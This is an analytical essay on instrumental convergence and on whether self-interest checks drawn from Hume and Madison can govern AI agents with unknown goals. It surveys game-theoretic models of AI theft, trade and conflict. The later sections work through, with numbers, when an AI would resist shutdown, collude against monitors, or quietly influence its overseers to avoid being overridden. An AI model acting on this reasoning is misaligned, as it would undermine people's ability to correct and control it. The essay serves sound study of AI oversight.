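# Instrumental convergence as a source of predictable motives in AI agents with unknown goals

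## Checks that rely on self-interest, and the problem of unknown goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek many of the same intermediate things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), warned that an advanced AI with a harmless purpose could still have reason to resist shutdown and take what belongs to others. An "agent" here is any system, human or artificial, that picks actions for their expected effect on some goal. Saying that it "wants" something means only that its choices tend toward that thing.

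The thesis may also help in designing institutions. Constitutions, courts and audits restrain ambitious people partly because their designers know roughly what ambitious people want. If nearly every capable AI agent seeks survival and resources, whatever its ultimate aim, designers may know enough about such agents to restrain them in the same way. Whether they do depends on what such restraints require, a question that eighteenth-century political writers examined in some detail.

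### Hume's knave and Madison's ambition

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorses a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only private interest. The designer then uses that interest to govern each man and make him serve the public despite his greed and ambition. Without such an arrangement, Hume says, citizens can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which he considers no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, later borrowed the maxim from Hume's essay.

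Hume finds it strange that the maxim of treating everyone as a knave should be true in politics but "false in fact", and he gives two reasons why it is still sound. People behave worse in groups than alone, since a man's own party will applaud whatever helps it, and he soon stops caring what its opponents think. Assemblies also decide by majority, so a self-interested majority is enough to make the whole body act as if no member cared about the public. The knave assumption is therefore a rule for designing institutions to withstand the worst case, even if that case is rare.

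Hume's example is the British House of Commons, which by his account had the power to take over the rest of the government. It alone could grant the money that the executive needed. The royal veto had become a formality, and the Lords could not keep their power without the crown's support. Hume supposes that Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that such a body would make itself absolute. He explains that it had not done so because its interest as a body conflicted with the interests of its members. The crown had many offices and honours to give away, and most members would have lost their chance of receiving one if the Commons had stripped the crown of its powers. Critics called this patronage corruption, but Hume thought that some degree of it was inseparable from a mixed constitution.

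He adds two qualifications. Patronage was enough only with help from the "honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his best case does not depend on knavery alone. He also thought it hard to set the crown's share of power, because one person held it, and that person's ambition and ability might be great or small. Checks work more regularly on large assemblies, whose members can be presumed to be much alike.

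Nearly half a century later, in *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), James Madison applied similar reasoning to the proposed constitution. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison argued that written boundaries between the departments of government would not be enough. The people in each department also need the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An official whose standing depends on the powers of the office will defend those powers when someone else tries to take them.

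Much of the essay concerns the conditions under which this works. Madison argues that members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for pay, because judges who owed their salaries to the legislature's favour would be independent in name only. The legislature is the strongest branch, so he would divide it into two houses elected in different ways. He would strengthen the weaker executive, but doubts that an absolute veto is the answer, since a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Finally, he worries that a majority with a common interest can oppress everyone else. His remedy is a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority is very unlikely to form.

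The two essays suggest four conditions for a check that relies on self-interest. The designer must know something that the agent wants, as Hume knew that members of Parliament wanted offices. Someone must be able to grant or withhold that thing depending on how the agent behaves. A rival with opposing interests must stand to gain by noticing and resisting an abuse. Finally, the agent must expect to gain more by staying inside the rules than by joining with others to overturn them. Patronage met this last condition in the Commons, and Madison's multiplicity of interests protects it.

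The first condition is easy to overlook because humans nearly always meet it. A comment on Hume's essay at the economics website Econlib suggests that a ruler with defects of character or mind, such as the emperors Caligula and Nero, could be more dangerous than a knave. A knave at least responds to the rewards and penalties the designer had in mind.

### An agent whose ends nobody knows

The designer of a check on human officials can assume from common experience that they want money, office, reputation and liberty. Bostrom argues that this experience is a poor guide to artificial minds. He says human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, in which even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An AI's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi without end, or maximise the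 number of paperclips in existence. Such an agent would not care about promotion or disgrace for their own sake.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers, who have all sorts of destinations but almost all stop for fuel.

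Bostrom argues that a designer cannot infer an AI's final goal from its intelligence by assuming that wiser agents want better things. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. He notes that the thesis can draw support from Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume is right, an agent may learn every fact and acquire no new desire. But the thesis does not need Hume's theory. It is enough that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce.

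Bostrom allows for exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a system that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open which goals engineers will produce and how hard it would be to produce a good one.

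Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a very intelligent AI will want. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives. We can also reason about what would be useful to it whatever its goal is. Few current systems fit the second case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that the first method is unreliable, because AIs made with present methods can end up with a wide variety of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. If they are right, we have to rely on the third method for most current systems.

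### Drives that follow from almost any goal

Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot that wants only to win games of chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the 2008 paper, he describes what such a robot would do if it were capable enough. It would win no more games after being turned off, so it has reason to stop anyone who tries to turn it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has reason to break into other machines. These motives for self-defence and theft come from its wish to win at chess and some understanding of how the world works, without anyone having built them in. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

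Omohundro (2008) defines "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have them. He starts from self-improvement. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a capable agent will study itself closely and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. It will also remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and others can exploit such preferences for profit. An agent without these inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Omohundro derives from this the drives to protect the utility function, to stay in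 existence, and to gain resources and use them well.

Bostrom states the idea more cautiously. His instrumental convergence thesis says that there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He also dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, and no one supposes that they have a tax-filing drive. The two lists overlap heavily:

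| What the agent seeks | Why it helps with most final goals | Omohundro's term | Bostrom's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that no longer exists cannot advance its goal | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Unchanged goals | A future self with other goals would work for those instead | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| Better thinking | Better decisions raise the chance of success | Self-improvement, rational behaviour | Cognitive enhancement |
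| Better methods | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| Resources | Most goals take matter, energy, time or computing power | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |

Influence over other agents matters a good deal to anyone designing an institution. The table has no row for it, but it follows by the same reasoning. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines resources broadly, as whatever makes further actions available to an agent, and influence over other people's decisions fits that definition. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* states directly that an AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few decisions that matter.

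Bostrom attaches conditions to several of the instrumental goals he lists, and some of these conditions affect what could serve as a penalty. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, so a threat to delete that copy might not deter it. An agent may change its own final goals if partners can inspect them and would otherwise refuse to deal with it. An agent that faces competitors of similar strength may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on GreaterWrong, cautions that such claims describe a default across most possible goals, and that an engineer who set out to build an exception might succeed.

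### What a chess player's opponent can predict

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to answer the common objection that nobody can foresee the behaviour of something much cleverer than themselves. A person playing a far stronger chess program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. As the program gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier. On this view, predicting convergent drives is like predicting the result of the game. Bostrom similarly holds that one can expect an agent to pursue the instrumental values, but not foresee the particular actions by which it will do so.

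The comparison with chess makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is. Everyone knows what a chess program is trying to achieve, but here the agent's final goal is unknown, and the prediction concerns something the agent will want as a means to that goal. The designer of a check also needs to predict how the agent will act, not just the outcome. A threat to cut off an agent's computing power works only if the agent responds by behaving well, and it could instead respond by hiding its misconduct better.

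Chess also shows how readily an agent can abandon an instrumental goal. As GreaterWrong points out, a program that protects its pawns in most positions will give one up at once if that leads to checkmate. An official who loves money for its own sake will be reluctant to lose it under almost any circumstances, but an AI that values money only as a means will give it up whenever doing so better serves its final goal, and the designer does not know when that will be.

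### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the case for checks on agents with unknown goals runs as follows.

1. A check that relies on self-interest can work on an agent only if the designer knows something that the agent wants.
2. The designer may not know a capable AI agent's final goal, and cannot infer it from the agent's intelligence.
3. For almost any final goal, an agent has a better chance of success if it survives, holds resources and influence, and keeps its goals unchanged.
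4. A capable agent will usually recognise this and act accordingly.
5. So the designer knows several things that the agent probably wants, without knowing its final goal.
6. Institutions can grant or withhold some of those things, can give a rival an interest in exposing abuses, and can make obedience pay better than revolt.
7. So checks that rely on self-interest can work on an AI agent whose final goal is unknown.

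The instrumental convergence thesis supplies steps 3 and 4. Its claim about "almost any final goal" describes the range of possible goals, but the inference to step 5 applies it to the designer's one agent, whose goal came out of a particular training process. Researchers have tried to establish, through mathematical work on power-seeking, how much a claim about the range tells us about a single agent.

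Step 6 includes three of the four conditions from Hume and Madison, and the thesis does not establish any of them. An agent could want electricity even if no one were in a position to cut it off. Whether an agent does better by obeying or revolting depends on the balance of strength. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity has less motive for conflict than a very powerful one, because the motive depends on how much the AI expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation.

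People who accept most of these steps still reach opposed conclusions. Some think the drives make such agents governable. Omohundro observes that laws and their enforcement usually keep even human sociopaths from doing harm, and he proposes a similar structure for autonomous machines, alongside cooperative goals. Others think the drives turn agents against the checks, because anything that can switch an agent off or limit its resources is an obstacle to nearly every goal it might have, and agents with different goals may share an interest in removing it. Still others think the drives predict too little to rely on. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, finds good support for the claim that AIs could develop such drives, but says that it takes further assumptions to claim that they very probably would.

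## The view that convergent drives make unknown agents governable

The instrumental convergence thesis implies that a capable AI agent will want electricity and computing power. People who think such an agent is governable add that somebody owns the power stations and data centres and can decide whom to supply. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call their version of this argument the "resource constraint thesis". They argue that an agent cannot run without computing power, so a legal system that can grant or seize it has leverage over any agent. They say other writers usually treat the pursuit of resources as a source of danger, whereas they see it as a way to govern agents.

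### A lever for each drive

The same reasoning applies to the other convergent drives. For each drive, an authority that controls the relevant asset can offer it to the agent or take it away.

| Convergent drive | Reward | Penalty | What the authority must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Continued operation | Shutdown | The machines that run the agent |
| Resources | Pay, more computing power | Fines, less computing power | Accounts, electricity, data centres |
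| Influence | Promotion, wider permissions | Removal from a post, narrower permissions | Passwords, credentials, appointments |
| Unchanged goals | A promise to leave its goals alone | Retraining | The agent's software |

None of these levers requires the designer to know an agent's final goal. Suppose one agent wants to compute digits of pi and another wants to count grains of sand. A court that halves their computing power sets both back without having to find out which is which. Employers similarly pay wages without asking what each worker will buy.

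But we can know that an agent wants zinc without knowing whether it will buy the zinc or steal it. The economist Thompson (2025) proposes in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that "economizing" is itself a convergent instrumental goal, because an agent does better at almost any final goal if it uses as few resources as possible to get what it needs. A designer could then steer the agent by changing how many resources each method takes. The agent would buy the zinc if stealing it took more resources than buying it.

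A penalty also has to fall on the agent that misbehaved, which Arbel and colleagues think is harder to arrange with AIs than with people. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a place where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins share all their aims, Anna will gladly confess so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI model could be in either position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights (the learned numbers that define them), partly to reduce the risks from models trying to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise will not reduce those risks if the agent with the goals is a single conversation or a swarm of cooperating copies.

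As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property and face lawsuits in its own name, and it would act only through a digital certificate held by its AI managers. An AI with different goals could use the certificate to spend the company's money on its own projects, so the managers have reason to share it only with AIs that have the same goals as they do. Companies that share it carelessly would lose their assets and run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect that each surviving company would eventually behave like one agent with one set of goals. The threat of damages could then deter it even if no AI inside it cared about the law. They do not think voluntary adoption will be enough, so the state would have to require A-corps, for instance as a condition of access to computing power.

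### Law in place of shared values

If these levers work, what AIs value may matter less. The economist Robin Hanson argued this well before current AI systems existed. He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for good opportunities to trade and little theft or violence, and cares little how the locals answer surveys about their values. While robots are roughly as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be as productive and law-abiding as possible. Once robots are vastly more capable, he thinks humans will be more like pensioners. They will have little labour to sell, but they could live comfortably on the property they own if the robots keep the peace with them under the same law they use among themselves.

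Hanson's argument relies mainly on the drive for resources, since an agent that can get what it wants through trade has less reason to take it by force. The argument does not explain why robots would keep respecting the property of people too weak to defend it. The AI researcher Katja Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely for this reason. She thought law might protect humans from AIs about as capable as they are, but not from far more capable ones. She then worked out an answer that partly changed her mind.

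Grace starts with the case for pessimism, which describes one AI facing one person. A stronger party gains by seizing someone's property if it is worth more than the cost of the theft plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. Once machines can replace a person cheaply and make much better use of the same resources, the AI gains from theft, and may gain from killing the owner. In a world with many powerful agents, Grace treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so any agent that tries to dominate a weaker one faces the combined strength of the rest.

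She gives two reasons why powerful agents might keep such a commitment even without human feelings. First, anyone who wants to break it has to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone they approach risks punishment for joining the plot, or even for failing to report it. Second, a successful plot shows that a minority can be robbed, so many of the agents who took part must expect to be in the next minority. Because the law that protects weak agents also protects strong ones from each other, an agent that wants to survive and keep its resources has reason to uphold it whatever its final goal.

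In this account, the powerful agents do the enforcing and humans contribute little. Grace acknowledges that compassion and conformity may help uphold the law in human societies, and that AIs might have less of either. As a partial test, she looks at people whom the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks they fare badly but much better than they would without law, though she says she has not studied the question closely.

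Grace also describes when the protection would fail. An agent stronger than everyone else combined does not need the law. Three agents who together are as strong as everyone else could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. A sharp line between humans and machines is also dangerous, because each AI could expect the others to take the same side without any plotting, and robbing humans would then look like a special case that threatened no one else. Grace therefore advises against separate laws for humans and AIs. She would welcome a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, along with trade and friendship between humans and machines, since these make it harder to guess who would side with whom.

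### Thompson's game of trade and theft

Hanson and Grace argue informally. Thompson sets out a model of an "acquisitive" superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or pay the cost of recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. Thompson ranks the payoffs without giving them values. The following numbers fit the ranking:

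| The AI's move | The humans' reply | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | None needed | 2 | 5 |
| Steal | Do nothing | 10 | −6 |
| Steal | Punish | −5 | −3 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. After a theft, the humans lose 6 if they do nothing and 3 if they punish, so they punish. The AI can foresee this. It would get 2 from trading and −5 from stealing and being punished, so it trades.

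Now suppose the humans would lose 8 instead of 3 by punishing the AI, perhaps because it runs the power grid and they would have to switch it off. After a theft they would lose 6 by doing nothing and 8 by punishing, so they do nothing. The AI foresees this too, compares 2 with 10, and steals. The punishment would hurt the AI as much as before, but it no longer deters theft because the humans would rather put up with a theft than punish it.

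The designer should therefore consider how much a penalty burdens the people who impose it, as well as how severe it is. Thompson's list of penalties includes fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond the AI has posted for good behaviour. The bond looks especially easy to use, because the authority already holds it. The model also implies that humans will let small thefts pass when punishing them would do humans more harm than the thefts did. Thompson accepts this, since societies also tolerate some crime. An AI that understood this could repeatedly steal amounts too small to be worth punishing, unless the humans had a reputation for punishing even when it left them worse off.

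In this version of the game, the AI's drive for resources makes it responsive, and the government enforces the rules. Thompson also assumes that the humans always notice a theft and are strong enough to punish it. Most writers who worry about superintelligence expect neither, so the rest of the paper puts the humans in progressively weaker positions.

### When nobody can punish the AI

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Humans can move part of their production to these rivals. The game now repeats without end. In each period the AI can take everything or "skim", taking little enough that humans prefer to stay. If it ever takes everything, the humans leave for good.

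Suppose that taking everything yields 10 once and 4 in every later period, while skimming yields 7 every period. The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, δ, which is the value it now places on a payoff of 1 in the next period. Taking everything is worth 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ), and skimming is worth 7/(1 − δ). The AI skims if δ(10 − 4) ≥ 10 − 7, or δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 70 and taking everything is worth 46. If δ is 0.2, taking everything is the better choice, worth 11 compared with 8.75 for skimming.

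The AI holds back, without anyone enforcing a rule, because it wants resources in the future and the humans can take their work elsewhere. Leaving helps the humans only if a rival would treat them better, and Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent. Leaving also doesn't help if the AIs collude. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed conditions to prevent such collusion.

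In the next case, one AI dominates and people cannot leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an "encompassing interest", which is the stake a ruler has in a population's productivity when it expects to live off that population for a long time. People who lose everything produce less, so a patient ruler taxes them and leaves enough to make work worthwhile. The reasoning is the same as in the previous case, except that the AI taxes people rather than skimming from them, and taking too much lowers their output rather than driving them away. Such a ruler might even commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people will invest more.

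Grace's pessimistic calculation is a serious problem for this case. The ruler has an interest in human output only while humans produce more for it than it could get by using their land, metal and energy for something else. Thompson replies with the principle of comparative advantage. An AI that mines zinc better than humans may still leave the mining to them, because its computing power is more useful on harder problems. This explains why the AI might not do the mining itself, but it does not show that feeding and housing miners would take fewer resources than building simple machines. Even if the argument succeeds, the result may be very bad for humans. Thompson notes that the same logic applies to enslavement, in which a rational owner would provide food and healthcare to the extent that they raise output.

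The last case removes the AI's long-term stake as well. It has one opportunity to take from humans and will then move on. Thompson's answer comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so the humans produce only enough to live on and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. In an example where this trade is worth 5 to the AI, it could instead get 3 by ignoring the humans and using its effort elsewhere, or 1 by robbing them of their small stock. The AI pays now and receives the zinc later, so it discounts the 5, and it will agree to the deal if its discount factor is at least 3/5. If it is less patient, it ignores the humans, who stay poor but keep what they have. The AI in this game cannot force people to work, although Thompson considers enslavement elsewhere in the paper. If it could,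 a threat to stop producing would be much weaker.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot impose credible penalties, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. Thompson thinks the third is unlikely, because a digital agent with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But an agent that lasts forever can still care only about what happens this year, if that is what its final goal concerns. The convergent drives do not determine how patient an agent is, so this part of the argument depends on the agent's final goal, which the designer does not know.

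An AI that needs nothing from humans falls outside all four cases. It might still harm them, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they could offer a self-sufficient AI.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Thompson's AI can always choose to trade, but a real AI could not under present law. It owns nothing, cannot enforce a contract, and belongs to a company that may delete it at any time. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, Virginia Law Review) argues that this legal position makes violent conflict the likely default between humans and capable, misaligned AIs.

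They reason from the owner's interests. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a strong reason to shut down or retrain the first, and the state will back its right to do so. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Each side can "attack" the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutdown, retraining and total control. The article gives these illustrative payoffs, with the AI's first in each pair:

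| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

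Harsher penalties do not help, because an AI that already expects shutdown cannot expect anything worse. This is a problem for two of the levers in the first table, shutdown and retraining. They deter an agent only if it can avoid them by behaving well, but developers have reason to use both on any misaligned AI they discover, however well it has behaved. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the law must first give AIs something to lose.

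In the model, a right not to be deleted helps if humans can transfer enough value to the AI to make obedience worthwhile and still do better than they would by leaving it alone. This is possible with the payoffs above, where humans who exploit the AI within limits get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. But if the gain from a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, no transfer satisfies both sides. The AI needs at least 1,000, which leaves the humans with 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. A promise not to delete the AI is also hard to believe, because every improvement for the AI comes at the humans' expense. Humans who expect AIs to grow stronger have a further reason to break the promise early.

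Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, all of which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Without courts, this exchange would be a small prisoner's dilemma, because each party does best by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. Courts remove that incentive by making a party that cheats pay damages. They can enforce a sale, though they could not enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, because no court would remain to hear the case. In the model, each sale gives both sides 3 points and they can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

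The proposal uses the drive for resources and leaves enforcement to courts. It also restores other means of influence, since a fine can deter an AI that has property and prospects. Salib and Goldstein cite supporting research on human conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people, who have reasons besides trade to avoid fighting their trading partners.

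The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than the article draws. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. But if each round is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of 3-point trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that level, no number of rounds is enough. The threshold changes with the payoffs, and it may be easy to meet if a round lasts a minute and hard if it lasts a year, but peace here also depends on patience.

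They also write that cooperation comes to dominate conflict. In their final table, though, a player that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, peaceful trade and mutual attack, and trade is the better choice only for a player that expects the other to trade too.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claims in other ways. Their argument applies to AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. It also requires human labour to remain valuable to AIs, because otherwise the gains from trade will end once existing resources have changed hands. They treat all AIs as a single player, arguing that copies with identical goals might act as one. Grace's argument needs many independent AIs that fear one another, so in a world that fits Salib and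 Goldstein's model well, humans would get little of the protection she describes.

### Changing the payoffs from outside

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply similar reasoning to groups of AI agents, such as pricing agents in a market. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they doubt that training can guarantee good goals, and add that a capable agent may set aside instructions that obstruct its goals. They would supplement training with an outside system that ensures misconduct would not serve an agent's goals, whatever they are.

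The system has three parts. A public "manifest" lists the forbidden actions and the consequences of each. A map of possible standings shows how an agent moves between them. In one version, an agent goes from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, with routes back for good behaviour. An enforcement engine applies the rules, using an "Oracle" that watches the agents' messages and recorded actions for violations and a "Controller" that imposes the penalties. Fines work through the drive for resources, while suspension works through the drive for influence because it limits what an agent may do.

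An agent gains u(a) from action a. If the action breaks the rules, the institution subtracts a penalty S(a), which leaves u(a) − S(a). The agent has no reason to break the rules if the penalty is larger than the most it could gain by doing so. For example, if cheating brings in 10 and the penalty is 12, the cheat ends up 2 worse off than an honest agent. This assumes that the Oracle detects every violation. If it catches only a quarter of them, the penalty for a gain of 10 must exceed 40.

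Pierucci and colleagues hold that the method works regardless of an agent's internal preferences. That is plausible when the gain from breaking a rule and the penalty are in the same resource, such as money. If an agent could make $10 by fixing prices but would pay a $12 fine, it would end up with less money for any goal, so the designer doesn't need to know its goal. But breaking a rule might advance the agent's final goal directly, as when a forbidden experiment would answer the one question it cares about. The agent's convergent drives would still give it a reason to avoid a fine, but the designer couldn't tell from them how much money it would give up for the answer, and so couldn't tell whether a given fine would deter it.

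Pierucci and colleagues see a related danger in the simplest version of their system, which has only two standings, active and suspended. An aggressive agent may accept an occasional suspension rather than change its behavior. More standings allow heavier penalties for repeat offenders, but they make the rules harder to calibrate and understand.

The scheme relies more on self-interest than Hume did, since he counted on some honest members of Parliament. Pierucci and colleagues observe that human institutions also draw on conscience and concern for reputation, and that AIs may have no reliable equivalent, so their system relies entirely on formal penalties. An agent will obey the enforcement engine only while it gains more by obeying than by disabling the engine. The proof also covers only agents that break the rules alone. Two agents that cheat together may gain more than they lose to the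 penalty, and if an AI does the monitoring, it could be one of the two.

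## The view that the same drives turn agents against the checks

The powers that let a check reward or punish an AI agent also threaten every one of its convergent drives. The agent may respond by behaving well, as Thompson and Arbel et al. hope. But whoever holds those powers will still have them, and may later use them against the agent for an unrelated reason. Disabling them would protect the agent from that too. A check that controls more of what the agent wants is a better deterrent, but the agent also gains more by getting rid of it.

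Nearly every final goal gives an agent a reason to remove the checks on it, so agents with otherwise different goals may agree to remove them. If a designer sets several such agents to monitor one another, they may work together against the checks instead.

### Human override as a cost to any goal

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) works out the argument for a single agent. The "veto" is the standing power of humans to change, limit, suspend or end whatever the agent is doing. Most goals take time to achieve, and someone may use the veto before the agent has finished. Let X* be what the agent would expect to achieve if nobody used the veto, v the probability that somebody does, and L the loss if they do. The agent expects to achieve X* − vL.

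Suppose an agent would achieve 100 if it were not overridden (X*), the chance of an override is 0.1 (v), and an override would reduce what it achieves by 60 (L). The agent then expects to achieve 94. Halving the chance of an override would raise that to 97, whatever the agent's goal is.

Clark concedes that this is nearly true by definition and depends mostly on its conditions. The goal must require the agent to keep running, and the agent must be "settled", meaning that it sees no benefit in being overruled. An agent may do better with overseers if it expects them to catch its mistakes, or if it is unsure what it ought to want. In the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an unsure agent has reason to leave the switch alone, because a sensible human's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be a mistake. Clark conjectures that training usually produces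 settled agents, but grants that the current evidence is against this.

Omohundro allows that designers may counteract the drives, but Yudkowsky doubts that training an agent to accept correction would work reliably. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he says that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a coherent design for an agent that would let itself be shut down without also trying to cause the shutdown. They failed to find one. He compares training an agent to accept correction to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on problems like those in training, but he expects it to break on new ones because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned.

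A motive can affect an agent only if the agent notices it, so Clark gave eight leading AI models, each from a different company, the premises and asked what followed. In a first trial with one answer per model, all eight concluded that a possible override lowers expected success, and five concluded that the agent has reason to make an override less likely. The other three did not draw the second conclusion because the prompt described the override as outside the agent's control. The planned score for this trial was still zero out of eight, because it required the models to say that the content of the goal made no difference. Clark then reworded the prompt to separate people's ability to intervene from their readiness to do so. Of 79 further answers, 60 stated the motive without hedging, and six of the eight models reached the whole conclusion in most of their answers. A single AI model scored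 the answers. The test also covers only what models can work out when asked, so it is no evidence that any of them acts on the conclusion.

### Managing the people who hold the switch

The distinction between ability and readiness matters for institutions. An agent can leave the off switch exactly where it is and reduce the chance that anyone presses it. Clark compares four responses to the veto: the agent can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove their power. The gain from a response, compared with complying, is

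qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the response works, Δ is what the agent recovers if it does, and c is what the agent gives up by trying. The chance that the attempt provokes an override is p, and d′ is the loss from that override. The last term, d, is the loss the agent already expects, which was 6 in the example above.

Clark declines to put values on these terms, but invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. If humans supply the agent with electricity and maintenance worth 10 to it, removing them recovers 6 and loses 10, so the agent would refuse even if removal took no resources and was certain to succeed. If the agent were nearly self-sufficient, it would lose only 1, and successful removal would leave it with a net gain of 5. Suppose that failure would lose it everything it has, worth 94. With a 90 per cent chance of success, removal is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 94,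 or −4.9, and the agent complies. At 99 per cent, removal is worth about 4, and the agent revolts. Heavier penalties cannot change that, because the agent already stands to lose everything if it fails.

An agent that would not rebel at 90 per cent odds of success would, with the same payoffs, still try to influence its overseers if the expected gain were positive. Suppose a quiet campaign to reassure them reduces its payoff by 0.2 and has an even chance of halving the probability of an override, which would recover 3. The campaign also carries a 1 per cent risk of provoking an override, which would raise the agent's expected loss from 6 to 60. The expected gain is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.54, or 0.76, so the agent would run the campaign.

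Clark observes the same pattern in human institutions. Employees, firms and contractors almost never overthrow the people they answer to, but they do lobby, withhold information, win over their regulators and make themselves too big to fail. The patronage Hume described may have kept the Commons from seizing the government, but it would not have stopped members from misleading the ministers who gave out the offices. A check on AI agents could succeed in the same limited sense, leaving all the rules and switches in place but no one still inclined to use them.

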